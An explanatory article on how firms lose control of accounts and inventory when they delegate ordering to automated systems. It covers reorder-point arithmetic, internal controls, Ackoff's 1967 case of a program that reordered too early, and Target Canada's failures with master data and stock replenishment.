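# Delegating business management to automated decision systems: how firms lost control of accounts and inventories, and the safeguards that address it

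## What firms hand over to automated systems, and how money and stock are normally controlled

An automated decision system is software that makes business decisions, such as ordering, pricing, buying or paying, without a person approving each one. Retailers use these systems to restock shelves, and brokers use them to send orders to stock exchanges. Since 2025, some firms have put a language model in charge of a whole shop. The systems often do the job better than managers would, but occasionally one leaves the people responsible for a firm unable to tell what it owns, owes or has ordered.

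Many of the largest American firms moved their most routine office tasks to computers in the late 1950s, according to the historian Thomas Haigh. A typical payroll program processed the staff records in ten or twenty separate runs, one of which might only deduct union dues. During the 1960s, consultants and computer makers promoted a "totally integrated management information system" that would tell executives about every part of the firm. Nobody managed to build one in that decade, but the idea that computers belonged at the centre of management survived. Stock control was well suited to computers because deciding whether to reorder an item takes only a little arithmetic.

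### Reporting, recommending and committing

Suppose a hardware shop sells white paint. Software that reports shows the manager that 190 tins are left and that customers bought 30 yesterday. She decides whether to buy more and sends the order herself. Software that recommends proposes an order for 500 tins, and nothing happens until she approves it. Software that commits sends the order to the supplier on its own. The shop then owes the supplier for 500 tins, and the manager may not learn of the order until it is delivered.

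In the strict sense, a firm delegates only when it gives a system authority to commit its money or stock, rather than asking it for facts or advice. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) draw a similar distinction in their general model of automation, which divides what a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Finer scales exist, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation. For money and stock the coarser division is usually enough, because a supplier can act on a valid order however much thought went into it.

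In practice, a system meant only to recommend orders can end up committing the firm to them without anyone deciding that it should. A manager who approves 400 proposed orders in ten minutes spends a second and a half on each, though on paper she authorised them all. Parasuraman and his co-authors warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Here, the manager's work has changed from buying to approving the system's proposals.

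### How automated reordering works

A reordering program starts from the stock record, the running count of each item in the computer. Every sale at the till lowers it and every delivery raises it. The program also needs the lead time, which is the interval between placing an order and receiving the goods, and the safety stock, which is extra stock that the shop holds against late deliveries or unexpected demand. Bricker, in *Reorder Point*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Iowa, gives the rule that connects them:

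**reorder point = expected demand during the lead time + safety stock**

If the shop sells 30 tins a day and the supplier takes five days to deliver, it will sell about 150 tins while it waits. With a reorder point of 150, it would run short whenever demand was above average, which is about half the time. The safety stock covers that risk. Bricker sizes it by multiplying the standard deviation of lead-time demand (a measure of how widely that demand varies around its average) by a safety factor.

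With a standard deviation of 50 tins, a manager who wants to get through 95% of order cycles without running out needs a safety factor of 1.65, which gives about 83 tins of safety stock and a reorder point of 233. In Bricker's worked example, with orders of 500 units, meeting 99% of demand without making customers wait is a less strict target, despite the higher percentage. It needs a safety factor of only 0.9 and a reorder point of 195, and the shop will run out in about 18% of cycles. Either target could be described as "good service", so someone has to choose which one the program will apply to every tin of paint for years.

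The supplier's punctuality matters as much as the customers' habits. When lead times vary, the formula for the scatter is:

variance of lead-time demand = (average lead time × variance of daily demand) + (average daily demand² × variance of lead time)

If daily sales have a standard deviation of 10 tins and the supplier always delivers in five days, the shop needs about 37 tins of safety stock to meet the 95% target. If the delivery time has a standard deviation of 1.5 days, it needs about 83. Someone who enters the supplier's promised lead time without accounting for late deliveries therefore sets the safety stock at less than half of what the shop needs.

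The program compares the reorder point with what Bricker calls the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus stock on order, minus units already promised to waiting customers. If it left out stock on order, it would order another 500 tins every time it ran until the first lorry arrived.

The arithmetic is sound, but it includes no check that could reveal a bad input. Some inputs come from the stock record and others from master data, the stored facts about each product, such as its size, pack quantity and supplier. If the reorder point is too high, the system orders too early, as an inventory program reported in 1967 did. Target's Canadian shops had trouble with phantom stock, units that are on the stock record but not actually there. Phantom stock can stop reordering altogether, because when there is nothing left to sell, the recorded quantity never drops to the reorder point.

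### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that a firm has given tools, such as email, a payment card or a database, and left to pursue a goal over many steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose how much an agent does without its user, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. They grade autonomy by the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest level. An agent that must ask before every purchase only recommends, while the same model with a payment card and no duty to ask can commit the firm to purchases. Older business software follows rules that somebody wrote in advance, and a manager could check a simple one, such as a reorder rule, by hand. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), from COSO, a committee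 of American accounting and auditing bodies, describes the output of generative AI as probabilistic and sometimes "confidently wrong", and says its performance can shift when a vendor releases an update. An agent given the same stock figures on two mornings could therefore place two different orders.

### The ordinary controls, and the clerk they assume

Long before they had computers, firms protected their money and stock through what accountants call internal control, the procedures by which a firm makes sure that its transactions are authorised and its records true. In the United States, listed companies have had a legal duty to maintain such controls since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. A board member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for company auditors, summarises the duty in a PCAOB publication, *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal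 Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*. Among other things, management must authorise transactions, and the company must compare its recorded assets with those it actually has at reasonable intervals and act on any differences. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes similar controls for federal agencies in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). It distinguishes preventive controls, which work before a mistake happens, from detective controls, which find it afterwards, and tells managers to consider preventive controls first.

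**Authorisation limits** are preventive. A clerk may order up to some amount, a manager may order up to a larger one, and two people must sign for anything above that. These limits catch a single large or unusual commitment, but they also rely on the clerk being slow. A clerk with a limit of £1,000 an order who places twenty orders a day can commit at most £20,000 before people have a night to reconsider. A program with the same limit that places twenty orders a second can commit £72 million in an hour without any single order breaking the rule. Preventing this requires an exposure limit, which caps the total that the system may have committed at one time.

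**Separation of duties** means dividing ordering, paying, receiving and recording so that no one party controls a whole transaction. The PCAOB guide gives an example of poor separation, in which one person earns commission on a sale, approves the loan agreement and reconciles the bank account. Dividing duties catches one person's errors and makes fraud harder, although GAO concedes that it cannot stop two employees who collude.

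They also assume that the second person examines the transaction independently. Suppose the master data lists paint by the single tin, but the supplier ships it in boxes of six. The shop needs 500 tins, and the ordering program orders 500 boxes. The receiving program expects 500 boxes, and 500 arrive. The payment program finds that the order, delivery and invoice agree, and pays. The three programs have checked one another, as the textbook requires, but the shop has 3,000 tins of paint. A storeman would have questioned the delivery when he had to find room for it.

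**Reconciliation** means comparing a record with an independent source, such as a bank statement or a physical count, and explaining the differences. It catches unrecorded payments, duplicate entries and mismatched amounts, but it is worthless if both records come from the same system. Because it happens after the event, its value also depends on how soon someone acts on the result. COSO gives the example of an accounting team that used generative AI to record expected expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and the monthly expense never reached the books. The team caught the omission in its month-end review, but the close took longer and the team had to make a correction the following month. That result is tolerable for one missing expense, but a month is a long time if the system is buying something every second.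 There may then be several million entries to explain, rather than a few hundred that a bookkeeper could explain in an afternoon.

**Physical counts** check the stock records against the goods on hand. *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, a since-replaced standard from the British audit regulator, the FRC, has the auditor trace recorded items to the goods, which exposes phantom stock, and trace goods to the records, which exposes unrecorded stock. Under the American standard, PCAOB's *AS 2510*, the auditor should ordinarily attend the count when a firm relies on counting alone to establish its quantities. An auditor who is not yet satisfied about those quantities cannot rely on the accounting records alone and must make or watch some counts.

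Stock control is weakest between counts. A shop clerk who keeps the stock record also walks past the shelf and will probably notice if it is empty. A reordering program relies only on the record, so an error can trigger unneeded orders or prevent needed ones until the next count. A count also won't include the 500 tins that the shop has ordered but not yet received, though the shop may already have to pay for them.

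An **audit** is an outside check on these controls. The PCAOB guide describes the "walk-through", in which an auditor follows at least one transaction of each significant class from its beginning, such as a customer's order, through the books and into the financial statements. This can show where errors could enter. GAO says that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones, and software may also be easier to check than a clerk, because a fixed program handles every order the same way. That advantage lasts until someone changes the program, and it is smaller with an AI agent, because the way it handles one order is weak evidence of how it will handle the next.

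All five controls depend on having someone to question. When a bookkeeper finds forty unusual orders, she can ask the clerk who placed them. The clerk may remember the reason, look embarrassed, or give an explanation she can check. A reordering program can provide only a log, and only if someone built one. An AI agent will answer fluently, but its answer is another output of the same model. COSO advises treating such outputs as claims that need validation, so the bookkeeper still has to find the invoice.

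### When a firm has lost control

Losing money and losing control are different things. A manager who buys too much paint in a wet summer has made a bad bet, but she knows what she bought and why, and she can stop buying. A firm has lost control of its accounts or inventory when the people responsible for them cannot answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Can they say what the firm holds and what it owes, including what it has ordered and not yet received?
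2. Can they explain why the system acted as it did?
3. Can they stop it in time?

A firm fails if the answer to any one of these questions is no, though some failures are worse than others. The shop with 3,000 tins might be able to explain the order within an hour by checking the pack size, but still fail on stopping because the paint has already arrived. Another firm might have a working off switch but nobody who knows there is a reason to use it. A profitable system can also fail, because if nobody can explain its orders, the firm will have trouble telling when its luck has changed.

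How quickly a firm must stop a system depends on the business. The paint order can be stopped until the supplier loads the lorry, which probably leaves a day or so. A system that trades shares may do the damage before anyone has worked out whom to call. The firm also needs a fallback, a prepared and tested way of running the business while the system is off. Without one, a shop will hesitate to halt its ordering program because the shelves would go empty, and orders will keep going out in the meantime.

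## An inventory program that ordered too early, reported in 1967

A program that orders stock too early doesn't cause shortages that would annoy customers, so a firm can run one for a long time before anybody complains. *Management Misinformation Systems* (Ackoff, 1967) describes a company that had run such a program for about a year. Russell Ackoff was a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and a prominent figure in operations research, which uses mathematical models to improve how organisations run. He found the fault while looking into something else.

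One of the company's larger divisions had bought about $2 million of equipment for a computerised system to control its production and stock. A year later, it sent the chairman a request, with a long justification, to replace that equipment with newly announced machines costing several times as much. The chairman admitted that he couldn't judge the request himself and asked Ackoff whether it made sense.

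The division briefed him in detail on the system, which was large but fairly simple. Each part had a reorder point and a maximum stock level. The computer kept the stock record, ordered parts when stock fell to the reorder point, and printed many reports. The division had therefore delegated its ordering in the strict sense.

Ackoff asked whether many parts had been above their new maximum stock levels when the division installed the system. Many had, so he asked for a list of about thirty and some graph paper. Overstocked parts make a good test because the program should not reorder them until the surplus and most of the normal stock are gone, and an early order is easy to see on a graph.

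Ackoff used old daily reports to plot the stock of the first part over time, with help from the system's designer. The program had reordered the part when its stock fell to the maximum. The designer was surprised and said that Ackoff had found one of the system's few errors by sheer "luck". Ackoff kept plotting and found that the program had repeatedly reordered early and that the stock had never gone much below the maximum. The program was using the maximum stock level as the reorder point for more than half of the parts on the list.

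He then asked about parts that the division only used together, such as matched nuts and bolts. The previous day's withdrawals differed widely for more than half of the pairs, and nobody could explain why. A gap in one day's figures is not necessarily an error, since a fitter might take a box of bolts on Monday and the nuts on Tuesday. But if the gaps were errors, the stock record was wrong too, and correcting the reorder points would not have fixed it.

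By the end of the day, Ackoff estimated that the new system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it replaced, mostly because of excess stock. Over a year, the extra cost would nearly equal the price of the original equipment. He recommended that the division redesign the system as quickly as possible and that the company hold off on the new machines.

### What ordering at the maximum does to stock

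The figures in this example are invented. A factory uses 100 units of a part each week, and the supplier takes one week to deliver. The factory keeps a safety stock of 100, orders 1,000 units at a time and sets the maximum at 1,100. The correct reorder point is 200. When stock falls to 200, the program places an order. Stock is down to 100 by the time the order arrives, and the delivery brings it back up to 1,100.

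Now suppose that the program reorders at 1,100 instead. The delivery arrives when 1,000 units are still on the shelf, and stock rises to 2,000. If each unit costs $20, and a year's storage, insurance and interest cost 25% of the stock's value, the two versions compare like this:

| | Reorder at 200 | Reorder at 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest stock | 100 | 1,000 |
| Highest stock | 1,100 | 2,000 |
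| Average stock | 600 | 1,500 |
| Value of average stock | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| Holding cost per year | $3,000 | $7,500 |

The mistake ties up an extra $18,000 and costs $4,500 a year, or $375 a month. That is small enough to overlook for a single part, but a division with 400 such parts would lose $150,000 a month. (Ackoff does not show his own calculation, so his figure may include the price of the surplus as well as the cost of holding it.)

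Both versions order 1,000 units every ten weeks, but the faulty one starts nine weeks early. A manager who watched only the supplier's monthly bill would see one early order and then nothing unusual. The surplus would show up in the stockroom, where stock of the part would be above the factory's stated maximum most of the time.

The real program probably did not order a fixed quantity, since Ackoff says its order sizes took account of the maximum. If it checked the stock once a week and ordered just enough to get back to 1,100, the factory would hold a little under 1,000 units and pay for a small delivery every week. It would have less surplus but place about ten times as many orders.

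### The "total" systems of the 1960s

The division was asking for bigger machines in the decade of the "totally integrated management information system". According to Haigh, the consultant Charles Stein described the idea in 1959 as a system whose mathematical models would immediately show how any decision affected the whole firm's goals. By 1961, John Haslett of Shell was claiming that his company was "on the threshold" of a totally integrated system. *An Overview of Management Science and Information Systems*, published in *Management Science* one volume before Ackoff's paper, set out the goals such a system should serve.

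Haigh traces much of the enthusiasm to people who stood to gain from it. Corporate specialists in office procedures, who called themselves "systems men", wanted authority over the firm's computers and a status closer to that of executives. Computer makers wanted to sell more expensive equipment. Their salesmen had an easier job because the promised benefit was better management overall, which nobody could measure. One textbook approvingly quoted a General Electric manager who said that a system wasn't a management information system if cost savings could justify it.

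A 1963 McKinsey study reported that two-thirds of large companies were failing to achieve ordinary savings, and recommended, among other things, that firms apply computers more aggressively to management. The division Ackoff describes would have fit this pattern, since it was losing money on its computer and wanted several times more computing capacity, but he does not say what its justification contained.

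The movement's most vocal critic was John Dearden, an expert on financial controls. He denied that any one set of principles could cover a firm's marketing, finance and production, but according to Haigh, Dearden conceded some success in linking production, distribution and ordering. The failed system that Ackoff found was in this comparatively promising area, and it did little more than compare two numbers. In a much-quoted 1968 report, McKinsey dismissed total systems almost in passing and told executives not to "abdicate control to staff specialists".

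### How managers hand over control without deciding to

Ackoff thought the designers of these systems shared five mistaken assumptions. They believed that managers' main problem was a lack of relevant information, that managers needed whatever information they asked for, that having it would improve their decisions, that more communication between departments would improve results, and that managers needed to know how to use a system but not how it worked.

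He argued that managers had far too much irrelevant information, contrary to the belief that they lacked information. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages. The division with the faulty program also had plenty of reports, and they had contained the evidence of its error all along. Chervany and Dickson (1974), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Information Overload in a Production Environment*, gave some support to the idea that managers need less raw data. They had 22 graduate business students spend a weekend making production decisions in a simulation. Students who received the data as simple summary statistics made better decisions than those who received it in standard formats, but they took longer and were less confident in their decisions. The experiment was small and used students, but it suggests that managers' comfort with a report is a poor guide to its usefulness.

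Ackoff's example about communication was a department store that judged its buyers on how quickly stock turned over and its merchandisers on gross sales. The merchandisers asked for optimistic quantities, the buyers cut them, and the merchandisers adjusted their prices in response. He argued that with perfect information about each other, the two departments would have continued until the store bought and sold nothing. The organisational theorist Argyris (1982) saw something similar at another company. Its top managers hoped that a new structure and a new financial information system would curb the rivalry among them. A year later, some errors were gone, but the harder ones were hidden in the new system.

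Ackoff used the inventory case as evidence against the fifth assumption. Designers tried to make their systems unobtrusive to avoid frightening managers, and assured them that they only needed to know how to get the information. Managers who accepted this could not evaluate the system, and many were afraid that trying would expose their ignorance publicly. Control therefore passed to the system's designers and operators, who in Ackoff's view seldom had any managerial competence. The division's managers could have asked all the questions he did, but they felt unqualified. He believed they would never have let a manual system get so far out of control.

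Ackoff wrote that no firm should install a system unless the managers who will use it have been trained "to evaluate and hence control it rather than be controlled by it". This is evidence against Haigh's reading, given in a footnote, that Ackoff thought executives cannot properly understand information and should rely on experts to guide them. Haigh's reading has some basis, because Ackoff did think that managers often use information badly and need decision rules or feedback on their results.

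### Predicted and actual outcomes

Ackoff thought that where a good model of a decision existed, the computer should make the decision, without a manager approving every order. Reordering a part is about as clear an example as any. But he told designers to assume that any system would be deficient "in many and significant ways", and to plan how they would find and correct the deficiencies. The firm should record the predicted outcome of each decision and later compare it with the actual one. The system should also report any departure from expectations automatically.

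Ackoff's example to follow was a company that had divided its market into about 200 areas. Each month, marketing managers entered their tentative plans for each area, and the computer forecast the results. The managers changed the plans until the forecast satisfied them. At the end of the month, the computer compared the forecast with the actual results. If the gap was larger than chance would explain, operations researchers looked for the cause, and if the cause was permanent, they changed the forecasting model. The system was only partly in operation, and Ackoff gives no figures for how well it worked.

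For the invented part above, somebody would have written down that stock should stay between 100 and 1,100. The first early delivery would have raised stock to 2,000, and that week's exception report would have listed the part. But the prediction has to come from outside the program. If the faulty program had forecast its own average stock, the forecast would have been 1,500, and a stockroom count would have matched it, so the comparison would not have revealed the error.

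### How much one case can support

Nobody can check Ackoff's story about the inventory program, because he names neither the company nor the division. He is also the consultant who solves the problem in a day. He admits that he caricatured the department store to make his point, but he doesn't say the same about the inventory program.

The figure of "more than half" refers to a list of about thirty parts, all apparently overstocked when the system was installed, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the inventory. It is also slightly odd, because if the program's logic had confused the two levels, the error should have appeared in every part that had fallen to its maximum. Perhaps some parts had not yet fallen that far. Or perhaps a clerk had entered the maximum in the wrong field for some parts, in which case the fault was in the master data.

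Either way it was a plain mistake, and an hour spent checking one part by hand should have found it before the system went live. One could reasonably conclude that the division needed a better tester, without concluding anything about its managers' education. But the designer had a year of daily reports and still believed that errors were rare. The managers were paying for the surplus and had more reason to look, so the case is decent evidence that somebody other than the designer has to check. It is weaker evidence that the checker must be a trained manager, since an outside consultant found the mistake.

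He was there only because an ordinary authorisation limit required the chairman to approve a large purchase of new machines. The request for approval led to the discovery that the program was buying too many parts, which might otherwise have continued for years.

Alfred Rappaport of Northwestern University replied to the paper within about a year with "Management Misinformation Systems—Another Perspective" (1968), in the *Letters to the Editor* of *Management Science*. Lyytinen and Grover (2017), in *Management Misinformation Systems*, counted almost 1,900 citations of the original paper and wrote that researchers in the field still regarded its arguments as valid and rarely debated them.

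Lyytinen and Grover did dispute the fifth argument. They wrote that business software has become so complex that "managers cannot understand how systems work anymore". Their example was Heathrow Airport, where a system combines several models to make hundreds of decisions about gates, refuelling and crews in real time. No manager could reconstruct how it reaches an answer. Lyytinen and Grover would keep managers responsible for judging the results and questioning the business logic behind them, because designers lack the competence to do so.

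For a reordering program, the two positions are close. Ackoff didn't need to read the code, because he plotted what the program had done and knew how stock should behave under a reorder rule. The hard part of judging by results is choosing which results to look at. In the invented example, a manager who cared only about never running out would prefer the faulty program, because it always keeps at least ten weeks' supply on the shelf.

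## Target Canada's stock replenishment, 2012–2015

Target, a large American discount chain, opened its first Canadian shops in March 2013 and closed its last in April 2015. The program that Ackoff examined erred towards too much stock, but Target Canada had overflowing warehouses and empty shelves at the same time. Much of the trouble began with the product data its software used.

The fullest account is Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target*, a magazine article based on interviews with close to 30 former employees a year after the company filed for creditor protection. All of them spoke anonymously, and Target declined to comment on specific issues. The court papers support the outline. Sandler (2015), the company's lawyer, conceded in *Target Canada Co. CCAA*, a letter answering suppliers' questions, that Target Canada had often been out of stock of important goods and overstocked on others.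 The most striking details, including the accuracy figures and the story of the switch, rest on Castaldo's interviews.

### Entering 75,000 products

In 2011 Target bought the leases of Zellers, a struggling Canadian discount chain, for about US$1.8 billion. It would owe rent on the shops whether or not they were open, so it planned to open 124 of them by the end of 2013. Its American ordering software needed time-consuming changes to handle Canadian dollars and French characters, so Target bought a ready-made system from the German company SAP and allowed about two years to get it running. Loblaws, a Canadian grocer, had allowed three to five years for the same job and needed two more because its data were unreliable. Target thought other retailers had gone wrong when converting their old records, and it expected to avoid the problem because it had no Canadian records to convert.

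Target Canada had to enter about 75,000 products into SAP from scratch, each with dozens of fields of master data. Young merchandising assistants, many of them straight out of school, collected the details from suppliers on a fixed timetable. One former employee told Castaldo that nobody had said the data "had to be right". Some assistants entered inches instead of centimetres, put the height in the width field, used the wrong currency or left out tariff codes. SAP passed the data to the programs that forecast demand, restocked shops and ran the warehouses, so a single wrong field could cause problems in several places.

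Investigators inside the company estimated that the information was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States. Castaldo does not say whether that means 30% of fields or 30% of products. If it means products, nearly every field could still have been right. For example, if a product has 60 fields, and each is right 98% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. The former employees' descriptions suggest that more than 2% of fields were wrong, but even a 2% error rate would be serious, because one wrong pack size can hold up a whole shipment.

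In the autumn of 2012 Tony Fisher, the president of Target Canada, stopped the merchandising department's normal work to have its staff check every product field with the suppliers. A buyer might have 1,500 products with 50 to 80 fields each, or 75,000 to 120,000 entries. A buyer working alone for a 60-hour week would have had two or three seconds for each entry. The exercise, called "data week", lasted two weeks and removed the worst errors, but departments were still doing smaller clean-ups the following year. Suppliers' product information is notoriously unreliable, and asking the supplier again does not provide an independent check, as opening a box would.

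### How the warehouses filled

The warehouses filled partly because Target's buyers ordered too much. Target had forecasting software, but it needed years of sales history to be useful, and the Canadian shops had none. Buyers relied instead on projections from headquarters in Minneapolis, which treated the new shops like established American ones, even in out-of-the-way places. Some buyers asked suppliers, who told them Target would sell double what Zellers had. One former employee said the company felt it had to assume sales would be good once it had signed up for so many sites.

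Sandler says that analysts at the Canadian head office wrote almost all the purchase orders, and that the system generated orders automatically only for some products with short lead times. She was describing the company's practice before it filed for creditor protection in January 2015, so the arrangements may have been different at the launch. On this evidence, Target Canada left most of its purchasing to people but delegated to software part of the next step, deciding when to move goods from the warehouse to a shop.

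Long lead times made bad forecasts expensive, since goods from overseas typically took three to six months to arrive. Suppose a buyer expects to sell 100 lamps a week and has to order them 26 weeks ahead, but the shops sell only 50. By the end of the first week she has already ordered 2,600 lamps for the first half-year, and 1,300 of them will be left over, enough for another half-year at 50 a week. She may be able to cancel some of the orders, though that helps less once the lamps are on a ship. Target's *Form 10-K* (2015), its annual report to American regulators, describes purchase orders as cancellable but says Target may have to reimburse the supplier for some costs.

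Wrong pack sizes then kept some of the goods from leaving the warehouses. In Castaldo's example, someone orders 1,000 toothbrushes and records them as ten boxes of 100, but they arrive as four boxes of 250. The warehouse software has no record of a matching shipment, so staff cannot process it and instead put it in a "problem area". SCDigest's *Wrong Units of Measure on Cases Played Key Role in Disastrous Launch* (2014) relays a similar example that Reuters got from two former employees of the warehouse operator, who found 12 shirts in boxes recorded in the computer as holding 24. That report came out eight months before the company failed, so it is useful support for what Castaldo's interviewees said with hindsight.

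The toothbrushes in the problem area were the opposite of phantom stock, because they were in the building but not in the record of usable inventory. They took up space, but stores could not get them. An analyst who saw no toothbrushes in the system might reasonably have ordered more.

By the autumn of 2013, lorries were waiting in the yards to unload. Target rented extra storage, but chose what to send there so haphazardly that people had trouble finding the goods again. One former employee called it a "massive black hole". The company could not reliably say what stock it held, or at least where it was.

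A smaller firm, totes Isotoner, had recovered from a similar mistake. In 1998 it moved its stock into an automated warehouse near Cincinnati and discovered that cases of 12, 24 and 36 items could carry the same label. SCDigest's editor, who helped run the project, says that workers inspected cases before using them and relabelled any that were wrong. This was slow, but it made the record match the goods. Target's warehouse workers sometimes changed the goods to match the record instead. If a crate held ten boxes of paper towels when it should have held twelve, they might cut it open, add two and tape it shut again.

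### Why the shelves stayed empty

Target's automatic replenishment software used the dimensions of every product and shelf to calculate when staff needed to bring out more of a product. Many of those dimensions were wrong. For example, if someone entered the width of a 4-inch (10.2-centimetre) carton as "4" in a field meant for centimetres, the software would calculate that 25 cartons fit side by side on a one-metre shelf that has room for nine.

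The fault was obvious as soon as the three test shops opened, and Fisher had the software switched off. Staff walked the aisles and checked each shelf by hand, which was slow and introduced other errors. Target switched the software back on later that year. The company could stop the system quickly, but it had to improvise a fallback in the same month it was due to open another 21 shops.

Shop staff could see which shelves were empty but could do little about it. Sandler says that individual shops made no ordering decisions except for perishables such as milk, and that headquarters did not regularly consult them. Headquarters relied on software that often showed the missing goods as in stock, and it learned of the shortages when angry shop staff telephoned.

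### Phantom stock

Phantom stock would produce this disagreement. Suppose a shop receives a box of 12 shirts, but the record lists 24, and the reorder point is 6.

| | Stock record | On the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| After the delivery | 24 | 12 |
| After 6 sales | 18 | 6 |
| After 12 sales | 12 | 0 |
| A month later | 12 | 0 |

Because there are no shirts left to sell, the stock record stays at 12, and the program won't order more until somebody corrects the record.

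Now suppose the box holds 24 shirts and the record lists 12. After six sales the record falls to 6 and the program orders another box, though the shop still has 18 shirts. Each further box adds 12 unrecorded shirts. The same kind of typing mistake can therefore leave one product permanently out of stock and another heavily overstocked.

Stock records can also become inaccurate without typing errors. Thieves take goods, staff break them, and tills fail to register sales. At Target Canada, some items would not scan, and some customers left before anyone noticed that their payments had not gone through. A product that leaves the shop without a recorded sale stays on the stock record.

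Even a slow loss of stock can leave a shelf empty for months. Suppose an item sells ten units a week, with the same reorder point of 6 and overnight delivery from the warehouse. One unit disappears every five weeks, which is 2% of sales. After 35 weeks, the record is seven units too high. When the shelf is empty, the record still shows 7, just above the reorder point, so the system stops ordering. If the next physical count is at the end of the year, the shelf will be empty for about 16 weeks and the shop will lose about 160 sales. At half that rate of loss, the record would be only about five units too high by the count, and ordering would never stop.

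Kang and Gershwin (2005), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, reached the same conclusion with mathematical models and simulations. They found that a small rate of undetected loss can cause severe shortages, and that the lost sales can cost far more than the missing goods. Wrong records are also common in established shops. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 shops of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. The share of products at risk of disappearing from the shelves would have been far lower, because the 65% includes small discrepancies and only a record that is too high can block an order in this way.

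A shop can look for phantom stock without counting everything by listing products that have stopped selling. If a product sells two a day on average and customers buy independently of one another, the chance of selling none in five days is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so a gap that long is a good reason to check the shelf. For a product that sells once a fortnight on average, the chance is about 70%, so the same gap is weak evidence of phantom stock.

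Castaldo gives no count of how much of Target Canada's trouble came from phantom stock, and some of the trouble turned out to have a different cause.

### The switch that hid missing products

In 2014 a small group of employees found that some of Target Canada's business analysts had been turning off the part of the replenishment system that ordered more of a product from the warehouse when a shop ran out. Turning it off also stopped the system from reporting the product as out of stock.

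The analysts had an incentive to do this because the company judged them on the percentage of their products that were in stock, and a low figure brought a phone call from a vice-president. If an analyst is responsible for 100 products and 30 are out of stock, her score is 70%. Switching the function off for 25 of those 30 raises her score to 93% if the system leaves them out of the calculation (70 of 75), or to 95% if it counts them as in stock. Either way, the warehouse no longer gets the signal to send the 25 products that the shops need.

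One former employee said that the analysts had worked out how to "game the system" without really understanding the consequences. Two people involved in the discovery acknowledged that some of it may have been human error, since the software was new to everyone. Whether it was deliberate hardly mattered to the company, because an analyst could change both the restocking of a product and the measure of whether the restocking was working, without anyone else seeing. Lyytinen and Grover wanted managers to judge complex systems by their results, but that fails if the person being judged can edit the results.

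People also made things worse by overruling the software and turning off its replenishment function. If the function had stayed on, it would at least have reported the empty shelves, though it could not have filled them while the goods were stuck in the problem area.

### The repairs of 2014

Fisher left in May 2014, and Mark Schindele replaced him. When Schindele learned that the function could be turned off, he ordered it fully activated, and the true in-stock percentages appeared for the first time. Castaldo calls them "pitifully low" but gives no figure. A team then built a tool that reported when anyone turned the function on or off and whether they had a legitimate reason, such as a seasonal product going out of season. For some products, the company also took the controls away from the analysts. The monitoring tool was probably the better fix, because someone still had to be able to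 stop reorders of seasonal products when their season ended.

Target Canada also added automatic checks on new data. If someone entered a product's bar code with a digit missing, SAP blocked the purchase order until the code was corrected. Target's American system already had checks like this, and a former employee blamed the delay in adding them in Canada on a lack of time. Such checks can catch an impossible value, such as a bar code that is too short, but not a plausible error, such as entering 24 shirts to a box instead of 12.

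According to one former employee, some of Target's larger suppliers misunderstood its delivery dates until 2014. Target gave the date when goods should reach the warehouse, but these suppliers took it as the date to ship them. Their goods would have arrived late every time, by the length of the journey. Other former employees said the mix-up had little effect.

By the second half of the year the company also had a year of Canadian sales to forecast from, and it concentrated on its 25 best shops and on basics such as toilet paper and detergent. The shelves were much fuller by Christmas. In Sandler's figures, inventory in the shops and warehouses fell from about C$4.3 million per shop in mid-January 2014 to about C$4.0 million a year later, so the company seems to have filled its shelves by getting better at putting goods in the right place, not by holding more stock. Within days of filing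 for creditor protection, it closed about 68,000 open purchase orders, which it could not have done without a usable list of what it had ordered.

### What it cost, and how much the data explain

The company's losses remained very large all the same. Target gives these figures for its Canadian business, in millions of US dollars:

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 1,317 | 1,902 |
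| Cost of goods sold | 0 | 1,121 | 1,541 |
| Pretax loss from operations | 447 | 1,018 | 869 |

*Factum of the Applicants* (Sandler, Dacks and colleagues, 2015), the company's argument to the insolvency court, put the total loss at more than C$2.5 billion before tax, over three times the loss Target had planned for. The worst quarter was the last of fiscal 2013, when the business lost US$329 million before interest and tax, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Pre-Filing Report of the Proposed Monitor* (2015). The warehouses had been overflowing that autumn, and Target gave markdowns on surplus stock as one reason for the year's loss.

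Leaving Canada cost Target another $5.1 billion before tax. Most of that was a write-down, or reduction in the stated value, of its investment in its Canadian subsidiaries. A year earlier, the Canadian business held almost $5 billion of property and equipment but only $488 million of stock, so unsold goods can account for only a small part of the write-down.

Surplus stock can explain only part of Target Canada's losses. In 2013 the company kept about 15% of its sales revenue after paying for the goods, while the American business kept 29.8%. With the American margin on the same sales, it would have made about $196 million more and still lost over $800 million. Low sales were the larger problem. In 2014 they averaged roughly $14 million a shop, compared with about $41 million in the United States, where the shops are somewhat bigger.

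Empty shelves must have cost Target some of those sales, but there are other possible causes. Wahba (2015), in *Target closing last of Canadian stores way ahead of schedule*, calls the old Zellers sites "dismal" and also blames high prices. Antony Karabus, a retail consultant quoted in the Trade Commissioner Service's *Lessons from the greatest supply chain disaster in Canadian history*, makes both complaints and adds that Target misjudged its Canadian competitors. In court, Target listed its scale, supply chain, prices, product mix and lack of an online shop among the causes.

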